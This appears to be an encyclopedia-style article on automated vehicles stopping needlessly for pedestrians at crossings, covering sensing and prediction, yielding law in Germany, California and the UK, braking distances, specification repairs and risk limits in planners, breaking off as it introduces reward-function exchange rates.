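# Overcautious stopping for pedestrians in automated driving

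## Pedestrian crossings and the decision to stop

Overcautious stopping is a fault in automated driving in which the vehicle stops for people who were not going to walk in front of it. It typically occurs at unsignalized crossings, which are marked pedestrian crossings without traffic lights, where law and behaviour determine who goes first. Human drivers occasionally make the same mistake, but automated vehicles can make it systematically. The vehicles in a fleet run the same software, so a rule that causes one unnecessary stop will cause another wherever the same situation recurs.

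An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, without a human driver watching, in the conditions its developers built it for. A car with an ADS might be doing 50 km/h on a city street, with a zebra crossing 80 m ahead. A woman stands on the pavement a step from the kerb, looking at her phone. She may be about to cross, or she may be waiting for a lift.

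### From sensors to brakes

The first stage is detection. Software sorts raw readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser light) into objects, each with a position, a size, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence in that label. Tracking then links the detections over time, so that separate sightings become one person with a speed and a heading. The woman with the phone has a speed of zero, which gives the system little information.

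Prediction extends the track a few seconds into the future. Because a standing pedestrian could do several things, the predictor often outputs several possible futures with a probability for each. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.8 to her staying where she is and 0.2 to her walking onto the crossing. The planner checks the vehicle's possible movements against these futures, the road layout and the traffic rules, and chooses one movement. The controller then applies the brake pressure that movement requires, which may be zero.

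The system repeats this chain several times a second, so the decision to stop is a plan that it keeps renewing and can drop. If the car begins to brake gently and the woman turns away two seconds later, the car can speed up again without having stopped.

An unnecessary stop can originate at any stage. In *On crosswalks and safety driver interventions for robocars*, Brad Templeton (2018) recalled riding in an early Google car that came to a crosswalk where Google had put a parking sign, about five feet tall, at the corner. The coarse lidar image showed a motionless upright object at the entrance to the crosswalk, where a person might wait to cross. The car stopped, and the safety driver had to take over to get it through. Templeton thought the car made the right decision given what it could detect, but he also thought that cars this overcautious cannot coexist with other traffic. He supposed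 that by 2018 newer cars could distinguish a sign from a person. The woman with the phone is a harder case, because correctly detecting her as a person does not settle whether the car should stop.

A behaviour specification is the written or formal statement of what the vehicle shall do in which situation, including when it meets a pedestrian. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) uses a pedestrian at a marked crossing as its running example. The obvious requirement is that the vehicle shall stop so that the pedestrian can cross, but the requirement also needs conditions, and it is difficult to decide what they should cover. For example, a person may cross a few metres away from the markings. An adult will probably let the car pass first, while a child may believe that the right of way holds there too. Developers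 have to assume something, and Salem and colleagues want them to record the assumption and its source so that somebody can later find the scene in which it fails.

A failure of this kind is a specification insufficiency, which is a gap or error in the specification that makes a vehicle behave badly even when it obeys the specification. ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, requires developers to identify insufficiencies that lead to hazardous behaviour. A rule that stops the car for everybody near a crossing is also insufficient, but developers who start their search from harm may well miss it because a stationary car looks harmless. The people affected also want different things. Salem and colleagues note that passengers could expect the vehicle to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians could expect it to slow down early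 out of respect for their right of way.

### Needless stops and missed yields

An automated vehicle can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian. A needless stop is a full stop for a pedestrian who was not going to enter the vehicle's path and had no claim to priority. A missed yield is driving on when a pedestrian was crossing or entitled to cross. Both depend largely on the pedestrian's crossing intention, meaning the intention to cross now, which the vehicle must infer because it cannot observe it.

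A planner might brake to a stop whenever the estimated probability that a pedestrian will cross exceeds some threshold. In an invented example, 100 people are near a crossing, of whom 30 intend to cross and have priority, while the other 70 neither intend to cross nor have priority. With a threshold of 0.5, the car stops for 27 of the 30 and 7 of the 70, which makes three missed yields and seven needless stops. With a threshold of 0.2, it stops for 29 of the 30 and 21 of the 70, which makes two fewer missed yields but fourteen more needless stops.

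Stopping for more of the people who are about to cross also means stopping for more who are not, though the size of this trade-off depends on the invented numbers. Some people in the two groups look the same to the sensors because they are standing still in the same position and posture. Any rule based on those measurements must treat them alike, so a rule that stops for more of the first group also stops for more of the second. If the rule is poor, the system can reduce both missed crossers and needless stops by making better use of its existing sensor data. Once it uses that data well, it can reduce both errors only with more information, from better sensors, a better model of how people behave, or a longer look at the person.

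A missed yield can kill someone, while a needless stop usually causes a delay of a few seconds, so a developer has good reason to accept many needless stops to avoid one missed yield. But needless stops may also carry some risk. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) recounts a case from the older literature on human drivers, in which a 34-year-old woman who was extremely cautious and often hesitated at yield and stop signs had four accidents in four years. None was legally her fault, and in three of them another driver hit her from behind. One case can't show how often this happens, but it makes it plausible that legally permitted hesitation can surprise the drivers behind.

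### The legal duty in Germany, California and the United Kingdom

Driving past the woman counts as a failure to yield only if she had priority, and the rules on priority vary by jurisdiction.

Section 26 of Germany's traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires vehicles other than rail vehicles to let pedestrians and wheelchair users cross if they recognisably want to use the crossing (*erkennbar benutzen wollen*). Vehicles may then approach only at moderate speed and must wait if necessary. A version with amendments up to January 2026, from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, keeps this wording.

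The driver's duty arises when others can recognise that a person intends to cross. Where the person stands is only evidence of that intention. Someone striding towards the crossing from several metres away may well qualify, but someone leaning against the signpost with their back to the road does not. The duty does not always require a full stop. Slowing enough for the pedestrian to cross comfortably ahead of the car meets the section's requirement.

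Other parts of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text require drivers to behave so as to rule out any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. But the text also forbids hindering others more than the circumstances make unavoidable, obstructing the flow of traffic by driving a motor vehicle slowly without good reason, and braking hard without a compelling reason when there is traffic behind. A needless stop in Germany may therefore break a rule, depending on how it happens.

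The code also covers pedestrians who have priority and give it up. A driver may rely on such a waiver only after reaching an understanding with the pedestrian. A human driver and a pedestrian can do this with a nod, but an ADS has no driver to nod, which makes it harder for the vehicle to use this provision to resolve a standoff.

California's duty to yield has a different trigger. *Vehicle Code section 21950* requires a driver to yield to a pedestrian "crossing the roadway within" a marked crosswalk, or within an unmarked one at an intersection, according to Public.Law's copy of the statute, which the site checked against the official version in July 2026. The duty depends on where the pedestrian is and what they are doing, and a person on the pavement is not yet crossing the roadway. A driver approaching a pedestrian within a crosswalk must also take all due care and slow down as necessary.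 Pedestrians may not suddenly leave the kerb into the path of a vehicle so close that it is an immediate hazard, or needlessly delay traffic while in the crosswalk.

California's official advice tells drivers to yield in more situations than the statute requires. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* says that a pedestrian who makes eye contact is ready to cross and that the driver should yield. A car specified from the statute alone would drive past people the state teaches human drivers to stop for.

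Under Rule 195 of the United Kingdom's Highway Code, as revised on 29 January 2022 and reproduced in *Zebra and parallel crossings*, drivers "should" give way to pedestrians waiting to cross at a zebra crossing, but "MUST" give way once a pedestrian has moved onto it. The government's guidance, *Pedestrian, cycle and equestrian crossings*, also calls for drivers to give way to people who are waiting. But Rule 19, reproduced in *Zebra crossings*, still includes a warning to pedestrians that traffic does not have to stop until someone has moved onto the crossing.

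"MUST" marks a legal requirement. "Should" is weaker, but courts can use a breach of a "should" rule as evidence in establishing liability, according to *Changes to the Highway Code* (2022), a notice on the official driving-standards blog. Another of the revised rules, H2, applies beyond marked crossings. As quoted in *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026), it calls for drivers at a junction to give way to pedestrians "crossing or waiting to cross" the road into which or from which they are turning. An ADS therefore has to judge who is waiting to cross at ordinary street corners, without crossing markings to narrow down where to look.

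| | Person already on the crossing | Person at the kerb who plainly wants to cross | Person at the kerb for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 26 | Must give way | Must give way | No duty to give way |
| California, section 21950 | Must yield | No express duty to yield; the official handbook has drivers yield after eye contact | No duty to yield |
| UK, zebra crossing | MUST give way | Should give way | No duty to give way |

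A general duty of care applies in every cell. Needless stops arise in the right-hand column's cases, where the yielding rules in all three places don't require a stop. These cases are hard to distinguish from those in the middle column. California's statute lets a machine work from the pedestrian's position, which sensors measure well, while the German and British texts depend on whether the pedestrian wants or is waiting to cross, which the machine has to infer. The developer must also convert "should" into a requirement that software can execute, and decide whether the car stops always, usually or only when convenient.

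### How early the car must brake

A purely positional trigger looks like an easy way out: ignore people on the pavement and yield to whoever steps onto the road. Stopping distances show why this fails at city speeds. A car travelling at speed *v* covers some ground during the reaction time *t* and more while it brakes at a constant deceleration *a*:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

These illustrative distances assume a level, dry road. At 50 km/h, the general limit in German towns, *v* is 13.9 m/s. An ADS that takes 0.5 s to react travels about 7 m before the vehicle begins to slow. Comfortable braking at 2 m/s² takes another 48 m, for a total of about 55 m. Hard braking at 7 m/s², which throws passengers against their belts, takes about 14 m, for a total of about 21 m.

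A comfortable stop from 50 km/h takes about 55 m, which the car would cover in 4 s at constant speed. To stop comfortably, it must therefore start braking about 4 s before it would reach the crossing. The longer it keeps watching the pedestrian after that, the harder it has to brake.

| Distance to the crossing when the system decides | Time to arrival at a steady 50 km/h | Deceleration needed to stop in time |
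|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 4.0 s | 2.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.9 s | 2.9 m/s² |
| 30 m | 2.2 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 21 m | 1.5 s | 6.9 m/s² |

If the woman steps out when the car is 15 m away, even the hardest braking in this example leaves it travelling at about 32 km/h when it reaches the crossing. California's statute forbids her to step out so late, but it doesn't protect her from being hit if she does. To respect the positional trigger and avoid emergency stops, a car has to anticipate when pedestrians will step out, as human drivers do.

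Comfortable braking has to start when the car is 4 s from the crossing. Rasouli and Tsotsos cite a mean walking speed of 1.49 m/s on zebra crossings, so a pedestrian who will reach the kerb just as the car reaches the crossing is still 6 m from the kerb when braking has to start, and may turn off before getting there. Someone already standing at the kerb is no easier to predict. Their survey also reports that German pedestrians accept gaps in traffic of 2 to 7 s and Indian pedestrians gaps of 2 to 8 s. A car 4 s away falls inside both ranges, so some people would walk in front of it and others would let it pass. A few will not have decided yet, so no sensor could detect their intention.

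If the car approaches more slowly, the system can watch the woman until the car is much closer before it has to decide whether to stop. From 30 km/h, with the same reaction time and the same gentle braking, the car needs about 22 m to stop, which is roughly what emergency braking needs from 50 km/h. German law requires drivers to approach at moderate speed, but only when somebody recognisably wants to cross. A car that crawled up to every empty-looking crossing as a precaution would conflict with the rule against obstructing traffic without good reason.

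## How widening a stopping rule multiplies stops

A stopping rule makes a vehicle stop at a crossing when the scene meets certain conditions. When developers find a case where the vehicle should have stopped and didn't, the easiest fix is to loosen those conditions. The looser rule covers the missed case, but it usually also makes the vehicle stop for people who were never going to cross.

*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of such a rule, a gap in it and a repair. The paper presents a general procedure for managing the risk of an ADS and uses the crossing only as an illustration. Four of its seven authors also wrote the ontology paper whose running example appeared above. (An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and relations that software can reason with.) The gap is the same in both papers, but the repairs differ.

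### Three rules for one crosswalk

An automated car approaches a T-junction in a German town from the left. A pedestrian intends to use a crosswalk (the paper's word for a marked crossing) just before the junction. The authors give no speeds or distances at this stage.

The behaviour specification consists of facts and rules. A fact is an established circumstance that can satisfy the "if" part of a rule. The example lists eight. Five concern detection: the car has detected the crosswalk markings, the crosswalk sign, the crosswalk itself, the pedestrian and the pedestrian's crossing intention. The others are that the pedestrian is near the crosswalk, that the car is near it, and that the car stops there. Three rules connect these facts:

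- Crosswalk rule: if the markings and the sign are both present, the crosswalk is valid.
- Position rule: if a pedestrian is near the crosswalk, the pedestrian intends to use it.
- Stopping rule: if a pedestrian intends to use the crosswalk and the car is approaching it, the car stops there to let the pedestrian cross.

The position rule is the weak point because it replaces the German legal test, whether someone recognisably wants to cross, with a measurement of where the person is. The woman looking at her phone a step from the kerb is near the crosswalk, so under this rule she counts as intending to cross, and the car stops for her. The rules also contain no condition under which the car may drive off while she stays there, so, read literally, they would hold it at the crosswalk until she left.

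The specification therefore produces needless stops even before anyone widens it. In the ontology paper, Salem and colleagues make the same assumption about position. They say it may be sensible for the scenes they consider but would probably need revisiting at a larger scale.

### The pedestrian whom the rules missed

Salem and colleagues look for danger in the rules using a hazard log, a running list of the known ways the vehicle could cause harm. Their log starts with one entry, in which a road vehicle collides with a vulnerable road user (someone without a vehicle's protection, such as a pedestrian or cyclist) at a pedestrian crossing and may injure them. They ask whether a specification that makes the car stop at the crosswalk could physically injure the pedestrian, and conclude that in this scene it could not.

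In a variation of the scene, the pedestrian crosses the road between the car and the crosswalk, some way before the markings. The condition "pedestrian near the crosswalk" is now false, so the position rule doesn't produce a crossing intention and the stopping rule doesn't apply. The car keeps to its target speed and may hit the pedestrian. The example leaves out the rules a real vehicle would also have about braking for anything in its path, so it shows only that these yielding rules fail for a person who crosses off the markings.

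The authors call this a specification insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448. That standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from such gaps and from performance insufficiencies, such as when a camera cannot detect a pedestrian at dusk. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives inadequate braking in a particular scenario as an example of a faulty specification.

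Koopman and Widen (2024) quote two more of the standard's definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance in which an insufficiency produces hazardous behaviour. In this example, it would be a person stepping out short of the markings. A hazard is a potential source of harm that the vehicle's hazardous behaviour causes. A rule that causes needless stops therefore falls under the standard only if a stop could harm somebody.

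### The risk figures and a misprint

Salem and colleagues next estimate how dangerous the gap is, and they stress that the numbers are rough and serve only to show the procedure. They imagine 1,000 automated vans operating in Berlin for 22 hours a day, all year. Each van has three near misses with pedestrians at crosswalks per year, and one near miss in 3,000 is fatal, so the fleet kills one pedestrian a year:

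$$\frac{1\ \text{death per year}}{1000 \times 22 \times 365\ \text{hours per year}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{deaths per hour}$$

The death rate for human drivers comes from accident records, which contain one fatal pedestrian accident at a Berlin crosswalk between 2006 and 2011. One death in six years, at 3.59 × 10⁸ hours of driving per year, gives 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. The fleet's rate is about 270 times as high, so it fails the paper's test that automated driving carry less risk than human driving.

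The calculation contains a misprint. The paper gives Berlin's annual mileage as 8.623 × 10⁶ km and divides it by an average speed of 24 km/h, which yields 3.59 × 10⁵ hours, a thousandth of the printed hours. A mileage of 8.623 × 10⁹ km yields the printed value. Only this larger mileage is plausible, because Berlin has about 3.7 million residents and 8.6 million km would be little more than 2 km of driving per resident per year. Recomputing the example from the printed mileage gives a human rate of 4.64 × 10⁻⁷, which is higher than the fleet's, so the fleet passes.

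Even with the right mileage, the comparison isn't evidence about real vehicles, because the authors made up the fleet's near misses and the share that are fatal. The human rate is also uncertain because it is based on one death in six years. A standard 95% interval for rare events runs from about a fortieth of that rate to between five and six times it.

To match the human rate, the imaginary fleet could kill at most one pedestrian at a crosswalk about every 270 years, but it now kills one a year. If everyone killed were someone the rules miss, a fix would have to protect more than 99.6% of these people. That target gives a developer a strong reason to pick a rule that covers everybody.

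### The authors' repair

Salem and colleagues set the safety goal of preventing collisions between vehicles and vulnerable road users at crosswalks. From it they derive the requirement that when the car detects a crosswalk, it must reliably detect whether pedestrians there intend to cross. The car should infer this from the current traffic context, including people who cross irregularly, and no longer only from a pedestrian's position near the crosswalk. Developers would go back to the legal sources, such as court cases, to find out what irregular behaviour they can reasonably foresee, and would write new facts and rules for it. Salem and colleagues think existing algorithms for predicting pedestrians make this feasible.

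This repair keeps intention as the reason for stopping, so it need not add a stop for every bystander. Whether it does depends on the meaning of "reliably", which the paper doesn't define. If it means only that the car misses nobody who intends to cross, a detector that reports a crossing intention for every person on the pavement meets the requirement, and the car would still stop for every bystander.

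### What a cruder repair costs

A developer could close the same gap with much less work by editing the position rule, for example by enlarging the area that counts as "near". In the ontology paper, "near" depends on which cell of a grid around the car the pedestrian occupies, not on a distance in metres, so redrawing the grid changes which pedestrians count as intending to cross.

This example uses invented numbers and the same mix of people as the earlier one. A car approaches a crosswalk 100 times, each time with one person nearby. Of these people, 30 intend to cross, and 70 neither intend to cross nor have priority. The position rule stops the car all 100 times, so 70 of the stops are needless.

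In another 200 approaches, the only person in sight is further along the pavement, outside the original zone. Ten of these 200 people cross the road between the car and the crosswalk, and the original rule misses all ten. The table compares that rule with one that uses a larger zone covering everyone, and with an intention-based rule that recognises nine in ten of the people who cross and wrongly stops for one in ten of the rest.

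| Rule (invented numbers, 300 approaches) | Stops | Needless stops | Missed yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position rule | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Enlarged zone | 300 | 260 | 0 |
| Intention rule | 62 | 26 | 4 |

Enlarging the zone prevents ten missed yields and adds 190 needless stops, or 19 for each missed yield. In general, if a share *p* of the newly covered people will cross, the price of each prevented missed yield is

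$$\frac{1-p}{p}\ \text{needless stops}$$

With *p* at 0.05, the wider rule adds 19 unnecessary stops for each necessary one, and with *p* at 0.01 it adds 99. This ratio probably rises as the zone grows. People who want to cross tend to gather at the crosswalk, while people waiting for a bus or looking in a shop window can be anywhere along the street, so each further stretch of pavement is likely to contain a smaller share of crossers.

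The intention rule does better than the original on both measures. But a developer who counts only missed yields would rank the enlarged zone first, because it has none.

On a busy street there may be several people in the zone, and one is enough to stop the car. If people stand along the pavement independently of one another and the zone contains λ of them on average, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). With an average of 0.5 people in the zone, the car would stop on 39% of its approaches to a crosswalk. A zone four times as long would contain 2 people on average, and the car would stop on 86% of approaches.

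Another crude repair is to drop the crosswalk condition, so that the car stops for anyone near the road. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 5 km trip passes ten crosswalks and the rule applies over 20 m of road at each, for a total of 200 m, or 4% of the trip. Without the crosswalk condition, the rule applies along all 5 km, 25 times as much road. The stopping rule would also need rewriting, because there is no longer a crosswalk to stop at.

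These edits can only keep the number of stops the same or increase it. If a rule applies when A, B and C are all true, it still applies in all those cases after C is deleted, and may apply in others. To remove a stop, a developer has to add a condition or an exception, and any addition risks a new missed yield.

### The companion paper's version

Salem and colleagues make an edit of this kind in the ontology paper. To cover a person who crosses short of the markings, they remove the pedestrian's exact location from the fact that establishes crossing intention, so a pedestrian at any position is now enough. They see legal support for the change because German courts have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings.

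The companion paper also acknowledges that the car would now stop for every pedestrian who stands on the pavement close to a crossing. It describes the specification as unfinished and says later versions will probably include further conditions, such as the pedestrian's posture. The paper therefore discusses overcautious behaviour, though only in a few sentences and without using the word "overcautious". It does not count the stops or address whether they could hurt anyone.

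Neither of the paper's more formal checks would have exposed the problem. One uses software to test the rules for contradictions, but a rule to stop for everybody contradicts nothing. The other tries the rules on two scenes. In both, the pedestrian crosses the road and there is no bystander, so a car that stopped whenever it detected a pedestrian would pass. The authors noticed the extra stops by thinking through what the edited rule would do in other situations.

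### Why repairs tend to add stops

In the example in *Risk Management Core*, harm means physical injury, the only hazard in the log is a collision with a vulnerable road user, and the scene contains only the car and the pedestrian. The argument that such an analysis favours stopping is an inference from these features. The paper does not claim that repairs tend in one direction or propose enlarging the zone, but its notation helps make the argument precise.

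Salem and colleagues write *T* for the set of behaviours that the specification requires and *H* for the set of hazardous behaviours. The risk from obeying the specification depends on the overlap between the two:

$$r_{\text{target}} = f(T \cap H)$$

Developers compare this risk with the acceptable level. If it is too high, they change the specification and recalculate. Once it is low enough, they add the risk from hazardous departures from the specification, *f*(*H* \ *T*), such as failing to stop because the sensors missed someone.

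Once a rule requires a needless stop, the stop belongs to *T*. If *H* contains only collisions with pedestrians, the stop is outside *H* and affects neither term. Developers could therefore add a thousand needless stops to the specification without changing the calculated risk, while each missed yield they removed could lower it. If this calculation were the only test, a car that never drove would pass.

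The paper does contain one check from outside the calculation. If a measure proves technically or economically infeasible, developers may replace it with another, for example by changing the conditions in which the vehicle operates. This check may catch only extreme cases, because an operator would presumably reject a van that never moved but could much more easily tolerate one that made a few dozen needless stops a day.

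Other worked examples also concentrate on too little braking. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, the hazardous behaviour is a failure to brake for a stopped vehicle. In *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in front of an automated vehicle that is going too fast to slow down in time. The specification omitted hidden areas where pedestrians may be, and the safety goal is again to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. A crude fix that made the vehicle crawl past every row of parked cars would not violate that goal.

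The parked-car example starts from a broader set of needs, including obeying the traffic code. Germany's code forbids driving slowly without good reason, which could have justified a second goal that limits the crawling, but the example doesn't derive one from the code. But three examples, two of which share some authors, can't show how the whole industry writes its hazard logs.

### Rear-end collisions are injuries too

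The inference needs a correction, because a needless stop can injure people. If the driver behind follows too closely or looks away, the stop may end in a rear-end collision, which counts as harm even under the narrowest definition. The crosswalk example leaves out such collisions because it has no car behind. If the developers added a following car, a collision after a needless stop would belong in the hazard log, and stops that could cause such a collision would belong to *H*. Which road users the developers include therefore matters at least as much as how they define harm. Counting only physical injury would still exclude the delay from a needless stop.

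An analysis that counts rear-end injuries could still favour the enlarged zone, despite its many needless stops. In the invented example, the zone adds 19 needless stops for each missed yield it prevents, so it reduces total injury if a missed yield does, on average, more than 19 times as much harm as a needless stop. If every missed yield were a near miss and, as *Risk Management Core* assumes, one near miss in 3,000 were fatal, the enlarged zone would cause more deaths than it prevented only if more than one needless stop in 57,000 killed somebody. Both inputs are invented and serve only to illustrate the comparison.

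Safety engineers have also dealt with unnecessary braking before. The forerunner of the current standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), has an annex with an example of how to define and validate an acceptable false alarm rate for automatic emergency braking. So the standard's general approach can accommodate a limit on unnecessary braking. But such a limit is easier to justify for emergency braking, which is hard and sudden and poses an obvious danger to the car behind. A gentle stop at a crosswalk gives the following driver more time, and a developer might reasonably judge the remaining risk too small to act on. The stop would still cause delay, but a log of injuries would not include it.

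Some of the same researchers have argued for counting more than injuries. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out that overly cautious driving, adopted as a safety measure, sacrifices mobility. They would extend "harm" to the violation of things people value, including mobility, and they want regulators to consider harms such as public inconvenience. *Risk Management Core* allows this, because it uses the narrow meaning of harm in its crosswalk example, while its general framework deliberately doesn't fix what counts as harm.

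A developer could therefore add "the car stops for a pedestrian who is not going to cross" to the hazard log and set a limit for it. Needless stops would then belong to *H*, and the 190 that come with the enlarged zone would raise the calculated risk. The developer would also have to decide how many delays are worth one injury. The framework includes a step for weighing different kinds of risk, but Salem and colleagues leave open how to weigh them in a way society would accept.

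## How a risk limit or a penalty can turn driving on into stopping

A car can start making needless stops without any change to its rules. Many planners estimate the risk of harm from each possible movement and reject any movement above a risk limit, the highest estimated risk considered acceptable. Lowering that limit slightly can make the car stop where it used to drive on. Software that learns to drive from rewards and penalties can change in a similar way when developers raise the penalty for a collision.

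### Rulebooks and measures of risk

A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by importance. Each rule has a formula that measures how badly a drive breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. Two rules can have equal rank, or designers can leave them unranked against each other if they see no basis for comparison. A drive that does worse than another on one rule can be better overall only if the other does worse on a more important rule. A slight breach of a more important rule therefore outweighs a serious breach of a less important one.

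The original rulebooks judge a drive afterwards, when everyone knows what the pedestrians did. A planner has to choose in advance. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adapts rulebooks to planning by giving each rule a risk measure and a limit. The risk measure turns the possible violations and their probabilities into a single number ρ. Only the amount by which ρ exceeds the limit γ counts against a movement:

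$$\max\{\rho - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

Movements within the limit tie on that rule, so less important rules can decide between them. Developers can choose from several risk measures:

- Expected cost is the average violation, with each outcome weighted by its probability.
- Worst case is the largest violation that could happen, however unlikely it is.
- Value at risk at level α is the smallest number that the violation stays at or below with a probability of at least α.
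- Conditional value at risk is, roughly, the average violation in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes.

Suppose a movement has a 0.5% chance of a collision. Its value at risk is zero at α = 0.99, because the violation is zero in at least 99% of cases. At α = 0.999, the value at risk equals the violation that a collision causes. Limiting value at risk to zero therefore caps the probability of a collision at 1 − α.

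### Four manoeuvres and one changed number

In Wongpiromsarn's example, an automated vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road. A group of pedestrians is walking along the pavement 25 m ahead, and there is no crossing. The example has four scenarios:

- With probability 0.98, nobody enters the road, whatever the car does.
- With probability 0.001, somebody enters it whatever the car does, such as a child who isn't looking or a person who trips.
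- With probability 0.009, somebody crosses if the car slows down at all.
- With probability 0.01, somebody crosses only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s².

Avoiding collisions with pedestrians is the most important rule, measured by the square of the speed at impact. Lane keeping comes next, measured by how far the car leaves its lane. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last, with neither ranked above the other. Traffic flow is measured by the speed limit minus the car's lowest speed, and comfort by the square of any braking beyond a comfortable 1 m/s².

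| Manoeuvre | Chance that somebody steps out | Collision violation if they do | Lane keeping | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 15 m/s | 0.001 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently at 1 m/s² | 0.01 | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s² | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Hold 15 m/s and swerve by 1 m | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the developers tolerate a collision probability of 0.001, holding speed barely passes the collision rule and breaks no other, so the car drives on. If they lower the tolerance to 0.0009, holding speed and slowing gently both fail the collision rule, which is the most important one, and only the full stop and the swerve remain. The car then swerves if the developers allow a lane deviation of 1 m or more. Otherwise it stops, because lane keeping outranks both traffic flow and comfort.

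The car stops even though stopping has the worst possible score for traffic flow. On these probabilities, nobody would enter the road in 980 of 1,000 such stops. In 19, somebody would step out because the car had braked, and in only one would somebody have stepped out anyway. So in 999 of the stops, everyone would have stayed on the pavement if the car had kept going.

The limit at which the car holds its speed depends on how risk is measured. With expected cost, holding speed scores 0.001 × 225 = 0.225, so the car drives on if the limit is at least 0.225 and otherwise stops or swerves. With the worst case, holding speed is allowed only if the limit is at least 225. If the limit is between 175 and 225, the car slows gently, provided that the lane-keeping limit rules out the swerve. A limit in that range would allow hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h but not at 54 km/h, which is hard to justify.

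Value at risk can also leave out a danger that conditional value at risk includes. At α = 0.99, gentle slowing has a value at risk of zero, because a collision happens in only 1% of cases. Its conditional value at risk is 175, the full violation in that worst 1%.

### When slowing down draws people into the road

In this example, slowing gently is the most dangerous of the four manoeuvres on average. It reduces the squared impact speed from 225 to 175, but some pedestrians take the slowing as a sign that the car is yielding, so the chance that somebody steps out rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The expected collision severity, which is the product of the two, rises nearly eightfold, from 0.225 to 1.75.

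In an illustrative extension of the same model, braking has a lower expected cost than holding speed only if the car brakes very hard. At 3 m/s², the squared impact speed is 75 and the expected cost is 0.75, more than three times the 0.225 for holding speed. Above 3 m/s², the chance of somebody stepping out doubles to 0.02, and the expected cost falls below 0.225 only when braking exceeds about 4.3 m/s². A planner using this model would therefore tend to choose either driving on or an abrupt stop.

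Wongpiromsarn assumed these probabilities for the example and did not measure them. But the finding about gentle slowing would hold even if they were far off. Slowing at 1 m/s² would reduce the expected cost only if the chance that it leads somebody to step into the road were below about 0.0003, a thirtieth of the assumed 0.009.

The safety of the full stop is much more fragile, because braking from 15 m/s at 4.5 m/s² takes exactly 25 m and leaves no room for a reaction time. If the system took 0.5 s to react within those 25 m, the car would still be travelling at about 30 km/h when it reached the pedestrians. With a 0.02 chance that somebody had stepped out, the expected cost would be 1.35, six times that of driving on.

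The example also leaves out other vehicles, so a driver behind cannot run into the stopping car and the swerve cannot cause a head-on crash. Including them would make both the stop and the swerve look worse. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best under every risk measure and limit, and cites preference data showing that people disagree about how a car should drive. The method lets a developer trace a stop to the rule and limit that caused it, but does not determine what the limit should be.

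### A crosswalk test with four limits

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, varied a risk limit in a simulated crossing. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must always hold and what must eventually happen. Their specification for the car is

$$\Box(p \to \neg c)\ \wedge\ \Diamond t$$

This means that whenever a pedestrian is on the crosswalk (*p*), the car must not be on it (*c*), and that the car must eventually reach its target area (*t*). The planner tries to reach the target soon while keeping a measure of risk below the limit. That measure is an expected cost in which later events count for less:

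$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \delta^{k}\, \mathrm{cost}_k\right], \qquad \delta < 1$$

Here *k* counts time steps, and the penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 8. Qi and colleagues discount later events because a plain probability of violation gives a distant danger the same weight as an imminent one, which may make a car react too early.

With limits of 0.1, 1 and 5, the car stopped for the crossing pedestrian, and it stopped closer to the crosswalk as the limit rose. With a limit of 10, it hit the pedestrian. This is probably because a collision counted once adds at most 8 toward the limit, so a limit of 10 allows even a certain collision. If so, a limit of 5 would allow a 62% chance of an immediate collision, so the car's stop at that limit isn't much reassurance.

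The pedestrian in this test was crossing, so none of these stops was needless. The test shows how sensitive the car's behaviour is to the limit, but not how often the car would stop for bystanders.

Qi and colleagues found that a single limit didn't work in more complex scenes, such as a turn across oncoming traffic. In a risky situation, there may be no plan that meets a strict limit. Raising the limit makes a plan possible, but it also makes the car too aggressive when there is less danger. They therefore introduced a soft limit of 1, which the planner is penalized for exceeding, and a hard limit of 2, which it cannot exceed. In the crosswalk scene, the risk peaked at 0.8, below both limits. The designers still had to choose by hand the limits and how much each kind of harm counts.

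### The exchange rate inside a collision penalty

In reinforcement learning, software learns to drive by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Even without an explicit risk limit, a reward that includes points for progress and a penalty for collisions implies how much collision risk is worth taking for a given amount of progress.

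Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out this exchange rate for reward functions from published research. They compared three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never moves. They then calculated the success rate *p* at which driving and staying put earn the same on average:

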